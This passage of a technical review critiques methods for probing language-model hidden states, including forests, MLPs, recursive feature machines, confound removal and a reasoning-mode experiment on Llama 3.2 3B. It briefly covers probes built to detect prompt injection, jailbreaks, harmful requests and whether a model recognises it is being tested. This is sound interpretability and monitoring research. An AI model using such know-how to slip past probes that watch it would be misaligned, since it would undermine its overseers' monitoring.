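Splitting on one coordinate at a time suits data in which individual coordinates have meanings, such as age or income. Directions in hidden states are usually spread across many coordinates. If the content and target directions in the first worked example are each spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, the target moves each coordinate by only 0.06, while content and noise together give it a standard deviation of 0.37. The best split on one coordinate is then right 53% of the time, whereas a linear probe can add up all 1,000 small differences and classify almost every state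 correctly. With 300 examples, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about 3 percentage points, so chance will determine many of the splits.

If the target affects only a few coordinates, the forest has trouble finding them. With 10 relevant coordinates out of 3,072 and 55 considered at each split, about 84% of splits have no relevant coordinate to choose from.

Rotating every state in the same way leaves all distances unchanged, and logistic regression with the usual squared penalty makes the same predictions after refitting, but a forest's predictions can change completely. Researchers can help a forest by rotating the states so that a few coordinates carry the target, or by extracting a target subspace first. Explicit deletion can also help. In the example, removing u raises the accuracy of the best single split from 53% to 56%, a small gain that adds up over many splits.

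A forest provides no direction to inspect or steer with. Its output is constant within each box formed by the splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Software can rank the coordinates by how much they contribute to the predictions, but the ranking doesn't show how to combine them, and a single coordinate of a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning.

There is little evidence on how well decision trees work as probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used five baselines on 113 yes-or-no datasets: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, an MLP and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. For each dataset, the paper reports the test score of the method with the best validation score. This shows how well a researcher can do with all five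 methods available, but it doesn't rank trees against linear probes. The LessWrong experiment on five reasoning modes also reports scores for a random forest.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested whether probes improve when their inputs are sparse-autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret than raw coordinates. Adding these probes to the five baselines slightly lowered average performance in Gemma-2-9B with up to 1,024 training examples. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, logistic regression on the original states generally did better than the sparse-autoencoder probes. The more interpretable inputs therefore didn't make the probes better at ignoring content.

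### Multilayer perceptrons

An MLP can combine coordinates before it applies a nonlinear function, so it can read rotated signals. It can also read signals that no linear probe can. Suppose emotional texts are split evenly between b = +1 and b = −1, where b is the coordinate along some direction, and neutral texts lie near b = 0. The two classes have the same mean, so a linear probe fails. An MLP can use two hidden units to compute max(0, b) and max(0, −b), then add them to get |b|, which separates the classes perfectly.

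This flexibility requires many more parameters. With 3,072 inputs and one layer of 256 hidden units, an MLP has about 787,000, compared with 3,073 for a linear probe. The MLP can therefore memorise a small training set more easily, and it has more settings to tune, such as its width and learning rate. Its gradient varies from state to state, so there is no single direction to inspect.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the MLP and the linear probe differed by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A further test on instruction-tuned models shows that such comparisons can easily mislead.

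| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, weak penalty | 0.935 |
| MLP on 64 principal components | 0.938 |
| MLP on the full state | 0.950 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.957 |

The weak penalty is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. Someone who left it unchanged would conclude that the signal was partly nonlinear, but with a stronger penalty the linear probe outperforms the nonlinear one.

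The result may not hold for every task. Lee and colleagues mention that Liang and Wang (2025) found that MLPs were better than linear probes at detecting hallucinations token by token in freely generated text. For prompt injection, Dong and colleagues report that several probe architectures performed well on new combinations.

### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) fits a nonlinear predictor and then extracts linear directions from it. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied the method to hidden states. It measures the similarity of two states with the function

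K_M(x, z) = exp(−(1/L)√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))),

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and M is a matrix that weights directions. M starts as the identity, which gives ordinary distance. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Fit a predictor f(x) = Σ αᵢK_M(x, xᵢ) to the target labels of the training states xᵢ.
2. Replace M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over those states.

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) points in the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Directions that barely affect the predictions get little weight in the new M, so content along them counts for less in the next round's distances. The distance has the form ‖A(x − z)‖ with AᵀA = M, so the method learns a linear map for comparing states, much as contrastive training does. The top eigenvectors of the final M are the extracted directions. If f were linear, its gradient would equal its weight vector everywhere,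 and the only direction with a nonzero eigenvalue would be the direction of an ordinary linear probe.

Beaglehole and colleagues compared single-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The first four rows below give accuracy, and the rest give F1, which balances the share of flagged texts that are truly positive against the share of positive texts that the probe flags.

| Test | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
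|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, hallucinated answers to questions | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| HaluEval, transfer to general hallucinations | 82.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| FAVA, any hallucination in a text | 63.9% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| HaluEval-Wild, six types of query | 70.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| AgentHarm, harmful requests | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| ToxicChat, toxic content | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| TruthGen, untruthful content | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

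The RFM came first in four of the seven tests. FAVA and HaluEval-Wild had only 100 and 50 test examples, and their differences are within the reported variation. The transfer test supports the method most strongly, but part of the gap there may come from a badly placed threshold. The logistic probe's F1 was 0.244, which suggests that it flagged few texts, and another detector with an F1 of 0.025 still got 67.3% accuracy. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show how well the directions transferred.

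Combining directions from all layers narrowed the gap between the methods on the main HaluEval test, with RFMs reaching 93.8% and logistic regression 93.5%. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also reports high accuracy for RFMs, such as 89.6% on JailbreakBench in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. It compares RFMs with two fine-tuning methods, which reached 66.4% and 64.3%, so the result is not evidence that RFMs outperform linear probes.

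The extracted directions can also steer a model. Beaglehole and colleagues steered two models towards JavaScript as they restated Python programs, and GPT-4o rated the translations from 1 to 5.

| Source of the direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 4.34 | 4.56 |
| Logistic regression | 3.83 | 4.53 |
| Linear regression | 1.22 | 4.56 |
| Difference of means | 2.61 | 1.38 |
| PCA | 1.01 | 1.00 |

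Here the logistic weights steered better than the difference of means, the opposite of Lee and colleagues' result. For translation between human languages, all five methods did about equally well. No source of directions is therefore reliably best for steering, so researchers need to test the options on the behaviour in question.

### Comparing the methods

The table combines these results with those for the projection methods. The scores come from different tasks and are comparable only within the same task.

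| Method | Labels needed | Accuracy | Transfer to new topics | What a researcher can inspect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting content directions | Content labels or neutral texts | Large gains for nearest neighbours, little or none for a linear probe with enough data | Content specific to a new topic may remain | The deleted directions | One PCA or a similar calculation |
| Difference of means | Target labels, ideally on matched pairs | 0.834 AUROC on hallucinations; competitive with about 150 texts | Cross-talk returns on new texts; directions differ between hallucination datasets | One stable direction | Two averages |
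| Linear probe with a penalty | Target labels, preferably for at least several hundred texts | 0.952 on hallucinations | 0.934–0.979 on new prompt-injection settings; poor between hallucination datasets | One direction, less stable and often far from the difference of means | Seconds, plus a search for the right penalty |
| Random forest | Target labels | Likely to be lower when the signal is spread over many coordinates; little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | A ranking of coordinates, but no direction | Hundreds of trees |
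| MLP | Target labels, usually for more texts than a linear probe | 0.952 on hallucinations; can also read nonlinear signals | No clear advantage over a linear probe | No single direction | More training and more settings to tune |
| RFM | Target labels, for as few as 64 texts | 91.6% on HaluEval, compared with 92.8% for logistic regression | 82.0% on general hallucinations, compared with 71.0% for logistic regression | Several directions, ranked by their effect on predictions | Repeated fits, each growing with the cube of the number of texts if solved exactly |

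## How projection fails and how to test the result

None of the scores above proves that a method has found the target. A projection can remove the target along with the content, and content it leaves behind can look like the target. There are tests for both failures, but some are easy to misread.

### Overlapping directions

Let the unit vector w be the direction in which the target changes a state, u the content direction and θ the angle between them. Deleting u leaves

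Pw = w − (uᵀw)u, which has length √(1 − cos²θ) = sin θ.

Projection therefore keeps a fraction sin θ of the target's length, which is 0.87 at 60°, 0.5 at 30° and 0.17 at 10°. When the content subspace has several directions, θ is the angle between w and the whole subspace, and the remaining fraction is √(1 − ‖Uᵀw‖²). Adding directions to U can lower this fraction but never raise it.

The damage also depends on how strong the content is. In the table, the target is +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 in every direction. The last three columns give the accuracy of the best possible linear probe.

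| Angle | Target length left | u deleted | Nothing deleted, content SD of 10 | Nothing deleted, content SD of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 60° | 0.87 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 30° | 0.50 | 89% | 89% | 98% |
| 10° | 0.17 | 67% | 67% | 96% |

Deleting the content direction u barely lowers a linear probe's accuracy when content is strong, because the probe has to give u almost no weight anyway. But the same deletion can lower accuracy from 96% to 67% when content is no stronger than the noise. Deleting extra principal components as a precaution is therefore risky, because later components are weaker.

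A researcher can't calculate θ directly from the two estimated directions, because noise in the estimates makes them look more perpendicular than they are. In the earlier example with 1,000 noisy dimensions, the difference between one matched pair had a cosine similarity of 0.22 with w. If w were at 30° to the content direction, the angle measured from that difference would be about 79°.

A better test is to plant a signal of known size. The researcher takes texts in which the target does not vary and gives them made-up positive and negative labels, in the same proportions for each topic as in the real data. They add a small multiple b of the estimated target direction to the positive states and subtract it from the negative ones. They run the whole procedure, including estimating the content subspace, and check whether a probe recovers the made-up labels. The proportions matter because target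 signal gets into the estimate of content through the association between topic and target.

Repeating the test with smaller values of b gives the weakest signal the procedure can detect. A negative result on the real target is hard to interpret without that figure. Planting the signal along a random direction would not test for overlap with the deleted dimensions, because deleting ten of 3,072 dimensions removes on average only 0.3% of a random vector's squared length. Even along the right direction, the test covers only targets that shift every state by roughly the same vector.

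The other test is to delete random subspaces of the same rank as the content subspace. If deleting the content subspace lowers the target probe's accuracy much more than deleting random ones does, either the content and target subspaces overlap or the probe was using content to predict the target. Testing on held-out topics helps separate these explanations, because a probe that relied on topic should lose little accuracy on new topics when the topic directions are deleted.

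The ranks have to match because deleting many directions damages the model regardless of which directions they are. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted random directions from the 128-dimensional states of a small transformer while it tracked how deeply brackets were nested. Deleting 32 directions reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 4%, and deleting 100 reduced it by 59%. Random directions also tend to carry less variance than content directions, so Jiang added controls whose variance was within 20% of the deleted direction's.

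### Labels that coincide

Overlap is a property of the model's states, but the choice of texts can cause a similar problem. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from examples) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). They labelled each task's reasoning type according to its benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, a logistic probe on the prompt's last token identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

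They then regressed the states on the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and kept the residuals. A new probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They concluded that the separation had been "entirely driven by format confounds".

That conclusion does not follow, because the benchmark label and the reasoning label are the same. Suppose a state is h = m_y + noise, where the mean m_y depends only on the reasoning type y and format has no effect. Regressing out the benchmark label removes m_y and leaves only noise. The result is the same if m_y instead depends only on format. The drop to chance would occur in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

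The original 100% is no more informative, and Sahoo and colleagues are right on this point. A probe for the benchmark necessarily scored 100% too. Their experiment shows that the design cannot separate reasoning type from source, but the model may still represent reasoning type.

They acknowledge in their limitations that regressing out the benchmark may remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only option count and response length. This would be an improvement, but it could leave other differences between the benchmarks in place. LogiQA and ARC both have four options, and a probe still separated them almost perfectly, possibly because they differ in subject and vocabulary. Regressing out response length would also remove some of the target if deduction leads to longer answers.

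One of their format results also looks wrong. They report that a probe given only the number of options reached 33.3% accuracy, but only αNLI has two options, so a rule that answers "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four would be right 67% of the time.

Sahoo and colleagues offer two other pieces of evidence that do not depend on the regression. One is a steering experiment, in which they added the difference between the mean states of two reasoning types to layer 32 while the model retried at most 15 tasks it had got wrong. The model solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when they instead added random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the steering direction, which gives the reported p-value of 0.286.

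This experiment is too weak to count against a distinct representation. It compares six solved tasks out of 15 with just under five. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 15 runs from 16% to 68%, and detecting a true difference of this size four times out of five would take roughly 500 tasks per condition. The number of solved tasks is also an indirect measure, because a model could use a separate process for each type of reasoning without solving more tasks when pushed from one type to another.

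The second piece of evidence comes from comparing the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, using cosine similarity between last-layer states. The intended description was the closest in 42.5% of cases, which Sahoo and colleagues treat as close to chance. If this covers all 750 tasks, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the agreement is well above the 33.3% expected by chance. Differences in subject between the benchmarks could explain the excess. But content can also easily dominate cosine similarity between whole states, so the low agreement is weak evidence that the model reasons in the same way throughout.

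The remedy is to collect texts in which the labels vary independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a prompt as a test. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova added the opening lines of a conversational test, and user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

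| Prompts | Correct answer | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Not a test | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Not a test | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect on the usual probe, so it had learned the layout of benchmark questions more than their style. At first, some rewritten requests also contained answers, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of them as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to about 94%, so the answers had partly hidden the probe's reliance on format.

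The last column is harder to interpret because every conversational test prompt came from a single dataset, and the training and test data contained the same four groups. The second probe may have learned to identify a prompt's source instead of learning to tell whether the prompt is a test. Evaluating the probe on prompts from new sources would show which it learned.

When two labels are associated but not identical, most of the evidence for distinguishing them comes from texts with unusual combinations. In the emotion example, topic and emotion agreed in 80% of texts, so a sample of 300 would contain only 60 texts with the unusual pairing. A researcher should report accuracy on those texts separately, because a probe that relies on topic can fail on them and still have a high average accuracy.

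### Content that survives the deletion

A content probe's failure after its direction has been deleted is very little evidence that the content is gone. The probe fails because that direction is missing, and a new probe may still find the content in other directions.

Jiang demonstrated this with target probes on small networks trained to track the parity of a binary string, the product of a sequence of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. Researchers often delete a probe's direction in a running model and use the loss of accuracy to measure how much the model depends on the information. Jiang fitted a new probe after the deletion. For bracket depth in a transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For parity in Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, the new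 probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

Jiang explains the result with a state that contains a binary target twice, h = (y, y). If a probe uses only the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still recover y from the second. The example depends on the choice of probe, because logistic regression with the usual squared penalty would weight both coordinates equally, and deleting the direction it learns would remove y entirely.

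Jiang then used INLP to delete directions until linear probes failed or the deletions reached a limit, and compared the damage with the effect of deleting random subspaces of the same size. The losses below are fractions of the model's above-chance accuracy, averaged over four runs.

| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, INLP directions | Loss, random directions |
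|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small Mamba-2 | 66 of 128 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 54% (50%) | 71% | 2% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 64% (50%) | 89% | 1% |
| Bracket depth, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 42% (9%) | 92% | 42% |

In the small networks, deleting only the probe's direction lowered performance on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%. That result alone would have suggested that the models hardly used the information. But the larger deletions were also incomplete, partly because of INLP. Among the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit. Because parity has two classes, deleting the single direction between their means would have achieved linear erasure, at least on the fitting data. Jiang did not test whether that deletion would have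 done as much damage.

Linear erasure may also leave information the model can still use. In one run on parity, deleting 23 directions reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4%, yet the model solved the task as well as before. Jiang does not establish how much information survives in nonlinear form.

To check a content deletion, a researcher should fit new linear and nonlinear content probes to the cleaned states and test them on texts not used to fit the eraser. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the remaining content is mainly a problem for nonlinear methods such as nearest neighbours, forests and MLPs, and less of a problem for a linear target probe.

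Residualisation, unlike orthogonal projection, can add content information, because its output depends on the topic label as well as the state. For example, suppose a sparse-autoencoder feature is zero for most texts, with an average of 0.31 on texts about trains and 0.34 on texts about tax. Residualisation turns the zeros into −0.31 for trains and −0.34 for tax, so a decision tree can identify the topic by splitting between those two values.

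Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found this effect in ordinary tabular data. They removed the target itself as the confound, which should have made prediction impossible. Logistic regression got worse, but random forests and MLPs each improved on seven of ten datasets. The AUROC of one small decision tree, which predicted which bank customers would open a deposit, rose from 0.75 to 0.98.

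Shuffling every feature removed all information about the target from the data, but the tree's AUROC was still 0.99 with the correction, compared with 0.48 without it. The same shuffling test can detect this problem in other data, although it missed one simulated case in which the leak depended on the feature having a different distribution in each confound group. Shuffling within those groups detected that leak. Weaker confounds, whose correlations with the target were 0.2 to 0.8, also seemed to leak on five of the ten datasets.

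Sahoo and colleagues' regression also removed the target label. A random forest might have classified their residuals accurately, but this would have been no better evidence about reasoning than the linear probe's failure. Hidden states are probably less vulnerable to this problem than sparse features, because their coordinates rarely have exactly the same value across many texts.

### Leakage and false discovery

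Leakage occurs when information about the test examples influences a choice made before the test, commonly the choice of layer. With 100 test texts and two equally common classes, a useless probe's accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 32 such scores, one per layer, would average about 60% if the scores were independent. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the inflation, but choosing the number of deleted directions on the same texts increases it.

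Using the test labels to choose coordinates is worse. Suppose 100 texts have random labels, and each text's state consists of 3,072 coordinates of pure noise. The ten coordinates most correlated with the labels will have correlations of about 0.3 in absolute value. If a researcher picks these ten using all 100 texts and then cross-validates a probe on them, accuracy will be over 80%. Picking the coordinates again within each training fold brings accuracy back to about 50%. A contrastive map trained on all the texts before cross-validation can even produce 100% accuracy.

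Leakage from the content correction can also bias scores downwards. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) predicted people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they fitted the regression for brain size to the whole dataset, accuracy sometimes fell significantly below chance, as it did for Zhuang and colleagues' mathematics questions. Fitting the regression within each training fold removed the bias.

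They also tried to balance brain size between the groups by leaving people out. This biased accuracy upwards, because it tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. Writing balanced texts from the start, as Anthropic did for its emotion stories, avoids the problem.

Snoek and colleagues concluded that regression within folds was the only one of these methods that controlled for confounds properly. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* found that it gave better estimates of performance on new data, though results were mixed when the new data came from a different dataset. Fitting within folds is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient, because Hamdan and colleagues also fitted their regressions this way and their nonlinear models still exploited the correction.

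Even without leakage, a score above chance may not reflect anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard brain-imaging analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar experiment with 300 film-review sentences and a BERT model with random weights. A probe on the model's states predicted the sentiment of the sentences better than chance, and several principal components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. At that threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 components unrelated to sentiment will pass. A correction for multiple comparisons removes most of these false positives, but it doesn't explain the probe's result. The probe probably succeeds because a random network still turns different words into different vectors, which lets it learn which words are positive.

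Comparing a probe's score on a trained model with its score on one with random parameters shows how much training has added. A better score on the trained model doesn't rule out spurious correlation, because training also makes topic and format easier for a probe to detect. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) argued otherwise when it made this comparison with Mistral-7B in probing for text genre.

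A text-only baseline is a more demanding comparison. It uses the same labels and folds as the probe but takes the text as input, usually as TF-IDF word counts, which give more weight to rare words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) classified questions by the kind of thinking they require. TF-IDF alone reached 73% accuracy, so a probe with the same score would have been no better than the text-only baseline, despite being far above the 16.7% expected from guessing.

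A probe may beat the word-count baseline just by reading ordinary word meaning. A hidden state is computed from the text, so the probe's lead shows only that the model has made some property easier to read. With few training texts, a word-count classifier cannot connect "superb" with "wonderful", but a language model has already learned that they are similar. Sentence embeddings from another model are therefore a useful second baseline.

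*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) combined several of these precautions in a test of probes for harmful requests. The training prompts came from XSTest, a dataset in which safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type, held out one group at a time, and chose the layer using only the other seven. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier.

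The lead was between 0.03 and 0.20 on 2,474 prompts from other datasets. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Holding out groups within one dataset had therefore not shown how much the probes relied on alarming language.

### A test protocol

These checks work best in a fixed order, with the final test topics untouched until the end.

1. **Count the combinations.** Tabulate the number of texts for each pairing of target and content label. If each target label comes from a single source, collect more texts, because no later step can separate the two.
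2. **Split by topic.** Set aside whole topics for the final test. Keep paraphrases, matched pairs and texts from the same template on the same side of every split.
3. **Fit inside the training folds.** This applies to means, scaling, the content subspace, contrastive maps and probes. Choose the layer, the number of directions and the penalty by a second round of cross-validation within the training topics.
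4. **Measure the damage to the target.** Compare the same type of probe on the original states, on the cleaned states and after deleting random subspaces of equal rank. Repeat the procedure with a planted signal.
5. **Look for remaining content.** Fit new linear and nonlinear content probes to the cleaned states and test them on new texts from the training topics.
6. **Run text-only baselines.** Use word counts, text length and sentence embeddings, with the same folds as the probe.
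7. **Permute the target labels.** Repeat every fitting and selection step with shuffled labels, many times.
8. **Score the final topics once.** Then change the model's states along the recovered direction and measure its behaviour.

The shuffling in step 7 should preserve the association between topic and target, or it will test the wrong hypothesis. If each topic contains both target labels, researchers shuffle the labels within each topic. For matched pairs, they swap the two labels in a random half of the pairs. If every text on a topic has the same target label, they have to shuffle the labels of whole topics. With three angry topics and three calm ones, there are only 20 possible arrangements, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.05, however many texts there are.

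If k of N permutations score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). A low p-value shows that the score is not due to chance in fitting and selection, but it does not rule out a confound. Sahoo and colleagues obtained p < 0.0002 for their 100% accuracy because shuffling the reasoning labels also broke the link between those labels and the benchmarks.

In an eight-fold test, any two folds share six of their seven training groups, so their scores are not independent. Tsatsos notes that confidence intervals calculated from the folds are therefore too narrow, and relies instead on agreement across four model families and on the separate test set.

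An intervention tests whether the model's behaviour changes when a researcher moves its states along the recovered direction or deletes that direction. The controls should be random directions, with pushes of the same length or, for deletion, similar variance. The outcome should be something the target ought to affect, such as the emotional tone of the model's text.

The best layer for reading a property may be the wrong place to intervene. In Mamba-130M, Jiang found that the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 23, but deleting its direction there lowered task accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The same kind of deletion at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points. So a researcher should test several layers and use the training topics to choose among them.

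A null result can also be uninformative because of the direction that was deleted. Many probes use coordinates rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so the researcher has to divide each weight by the coordinate's original standard deviation before deleting the direction from the model's states. This division increases the relative weight of coordinates that barely vary. For parity in the pretrained Mamba model, the resulting direction carried about as much variance as a random one, and deleting it reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. Deleting a larger subspace from the same model removed most of its ability to do the task.

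## The reasoning-mode experiment on Llama 3.2 3B

The LessWrong post *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* reports a rare direct comparison of a random forest, linear projections and a learned contrastive projection on one task. Its author gave Llama 3.2 3B simple topics, such as how to ride a bike or why the sky is blue, and used the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to assign one of five ways of reasoning. The task was to classify this reasoning mode from the model's internal activity as it wrote. The author concludes that this activity carries a signal about how the model processes a topic that is "orthogonal" to the meaning of the text.

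The basic design is sound. The model covered each topic in all five modes, so topic alone could not predict the mode, and the author tested the classifier on topics it had not been trained on. Sahoo and colleagues, by contrast, took each type of reasoning from a different benchmark.

### Features instead of hidden states

The classifier's inputs were mostly summaries of the model's activity over a whole answer. They came in four groups:

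- statistics of the logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, such as their entropy;
- attention patterns, which describe how information moves between tokens;
- changes in the key-value cache as the answer grows;
- principal components of the hidden states.

The attention and cache groups together had 366 features, about a fifth of the total.

The key-value cache stores the keys and values that attention computes for each token, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the keys and values at every layer are fixed functions of that layer's hidden states. In six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, recomputing them from the hidden states gave bit-identical results. The cache therefore can't hold information that the full set of hidden states lacks.

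This matters because the author claims the signal is in attention and the cache, and found that adding the principal components made results worse. PCA keeps the directions of highest variance, which in these texts may mostly reflect topic, so its failure is not evidence that the hidden states lack the signal. A supervised probe on the hidden states would have tested that, but the author doesn't report one.

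Cached vectors also contain plenty of content. In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the keys and values of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over tokens, heads and layers to get one vector per text. Classifiers using these vectors scored 0.59 on sorting encyclopaedia entries by category and 0.37 on sorting tweets by topic, compared with 0.95 and 0.71 for a dedicated embedding model. Features that track how the cache changes may contain less topic information than these averages, but coming from the cache doesn't guarantee that.

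### The three runs

The author ran the experiment three times, changing the modes each time to remove cues visible in the text. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a text judge, tried to identify the mode from the unlabelled answers alone.

| Run | Modes | Classifier | Text judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analytical, creative, uncertain, confident, emotional | 76% | 60% |
| 2 | Structured, associative, deliberative, compressed, pedagogical | 93% | 91% |
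| 3 | Linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive, dialectical | About 70% | 28% on Socratic answers |

In the first run, the judge identified every analytical and creative answer but only 33% of the confident and 7% of the uncertain ones. The classifier distinguished confident from uncertain answers with 76.7% accuracy, almost entirely from the entropy of the logits and the probability of the top token. Logit features were also the most accurate single group overall, at 57%, compared with 48% for attention and 41% for the cache.

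The second run was too easy because headings and other formatting revealed most of the modes. The author highlights the deliberative answers, of which the classifier identified 87% and the judge 60%. The judge did better on pedagogical answers, identifying 100% compared with the classifier's 80%. If this run had 15 answers per mode, as the first did, these are differences of four and three answers, respectively.

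In the third run, the author told the model to write flowing paragraphs in every mode. The classifier identified about 65% of the Socratic answers, while the judge mistook 12 of 18 for linear ones. The author suggests that the model planned its answer as a series of questions but wrote ordinary exposition.

The judge is a weak baseline because it apparently had no labelled examples, while the internal-feature classifier was trained on them. A word-count (TF-IDF) classifier trained on those examples identified 45% of the Socratic answers. It identified 95% of the contrastive answers, compared with 60% for the internal features, because words such as "however" distinguished them. Across all five modes, it identified about 68% of the answers, within two points of the internal features.

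The percentages for each mode in the third run are consistent with 20 answers per mode, or 100 in all. If so, the classifier labeled 13 of the 20 Socratic answers correctly, compared with nine using word counts. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 20 is 41% to 85%, and the author singled out the Socratic mode after seeing the results for all five modes.

The usefulness of the feature groups changed between runs. In the third run, cache features alone reached 64% accuracy and logit features were near chance. Removing the cache features from the full set lowered accuracy by 11 points, while removing the logit features lowered it by one. The author infers that the signal moved deeper into the model as surface cues disappeared. But the modes also changed between runs, which may explain the difference, because an instruction to sound confident or uncertain should affect token probabilities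 more than an instruction to reason by analogy does.

In another test, the author kept the mode fixed and changed only the temperature, the number that divides the logits before the software samples a token. Logit features distinguished a temperature of 0.3 from one of 0.9 with 90% accuracy, while cache features did no better than chance. This result and the third run show only that the two sets of summaries are sensitive to different changes. The author takes them as evidence that the groups are "functionally independent systems", but the model computes its logits from the final hidden state, which depends on the keys and values of earlier tokens.

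### Linear and contrastive projections

The author next tested whether a projection could cluster answers by mode. Linear projections gave negative silhouette scores. A small MLP trained with a contrastive loss raised the silhouette score from near zero to 0.18, and nearest-neighbour classification on its output had 63% accuracy in identifying the mode. With only the 366 attention and cache features, accuracy rose to 73%.

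The author concludes that the signal lies on a curved surface that linear methods cannot flatten. A simpler possible explanation is that the penalty on the linear maps' weights was too weak for about 1,800 features and 100 answers. Too weak a penalty also limited the linear probe in Lee and colleagues' hallucination experiment. A penalised logistic regression on the same 366 features would be a natural way to check this.

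The design also makes it easy to residualise by topic, even for held-out topics. Each topic has answers in all five modes, so a researcher could estimate the topic's mean from those answers without knowing which mode each one used. If linear methods then succeeded, their earlier failure would have come from topic variation rather than curvature.

Analogical answers may also account for much of the clustering. The author reports 100% accuracy and a silhouette score of 0.939 for them. If that score comes from the map with an overall score of 0.18, and the modes are equally common, the other four modes average about −0.01, which means they form no clear clusters.

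The improvement from 63% to 73% needs checking because much of it could come from selection. The author chose feature groups by their performance on the same answers that supplied the final scores. Four groups allow 15 combinations. If all 15 were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best would beat the average by about 8 points with 100 answers. Real scores would be correlated, which reduces this advantage, and selection alone could not lift accuracy from 20% to 73%.

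### The comparison with text

Word counts had almost matched the internal features, so the author trained the same kind of contrastive map on three inputs and tested each on held-out topics. The internal features reached 78%, sentence embeddings from the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reached 48%, and word counts reached 14%. The author doesn't explain why the internal features scored 78% here and 73% before.

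| Input | Ordinary classifier | Contrastive map and nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| All internal features | About 70% | 63% |
| Attention and cache features | Better than all features, no figure | 73% and 78% |
| Sentence embeddings | Not reported | 48% |
| Word counts | 68% | 14% |

The last row shows why the second column can't measure how much information each input contains. The same word counts support 68% accuracy with one method and less than the 20% expected from guessing with another. The contrastive map classified its training answers perfectly, so it had overfitted. (With 100 answers, 14% is only 1.5 standard errors below 20%, so it needs no special explanation.)

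One likely cause is that many of the rare words TF-IDF emphasises appear in only one topic. The map can use these words to memorise training answers, but it learns nothing useful about the words of a new topic. The method, which was meant to remove topic, therefore failed on the input where topic is most explicit.
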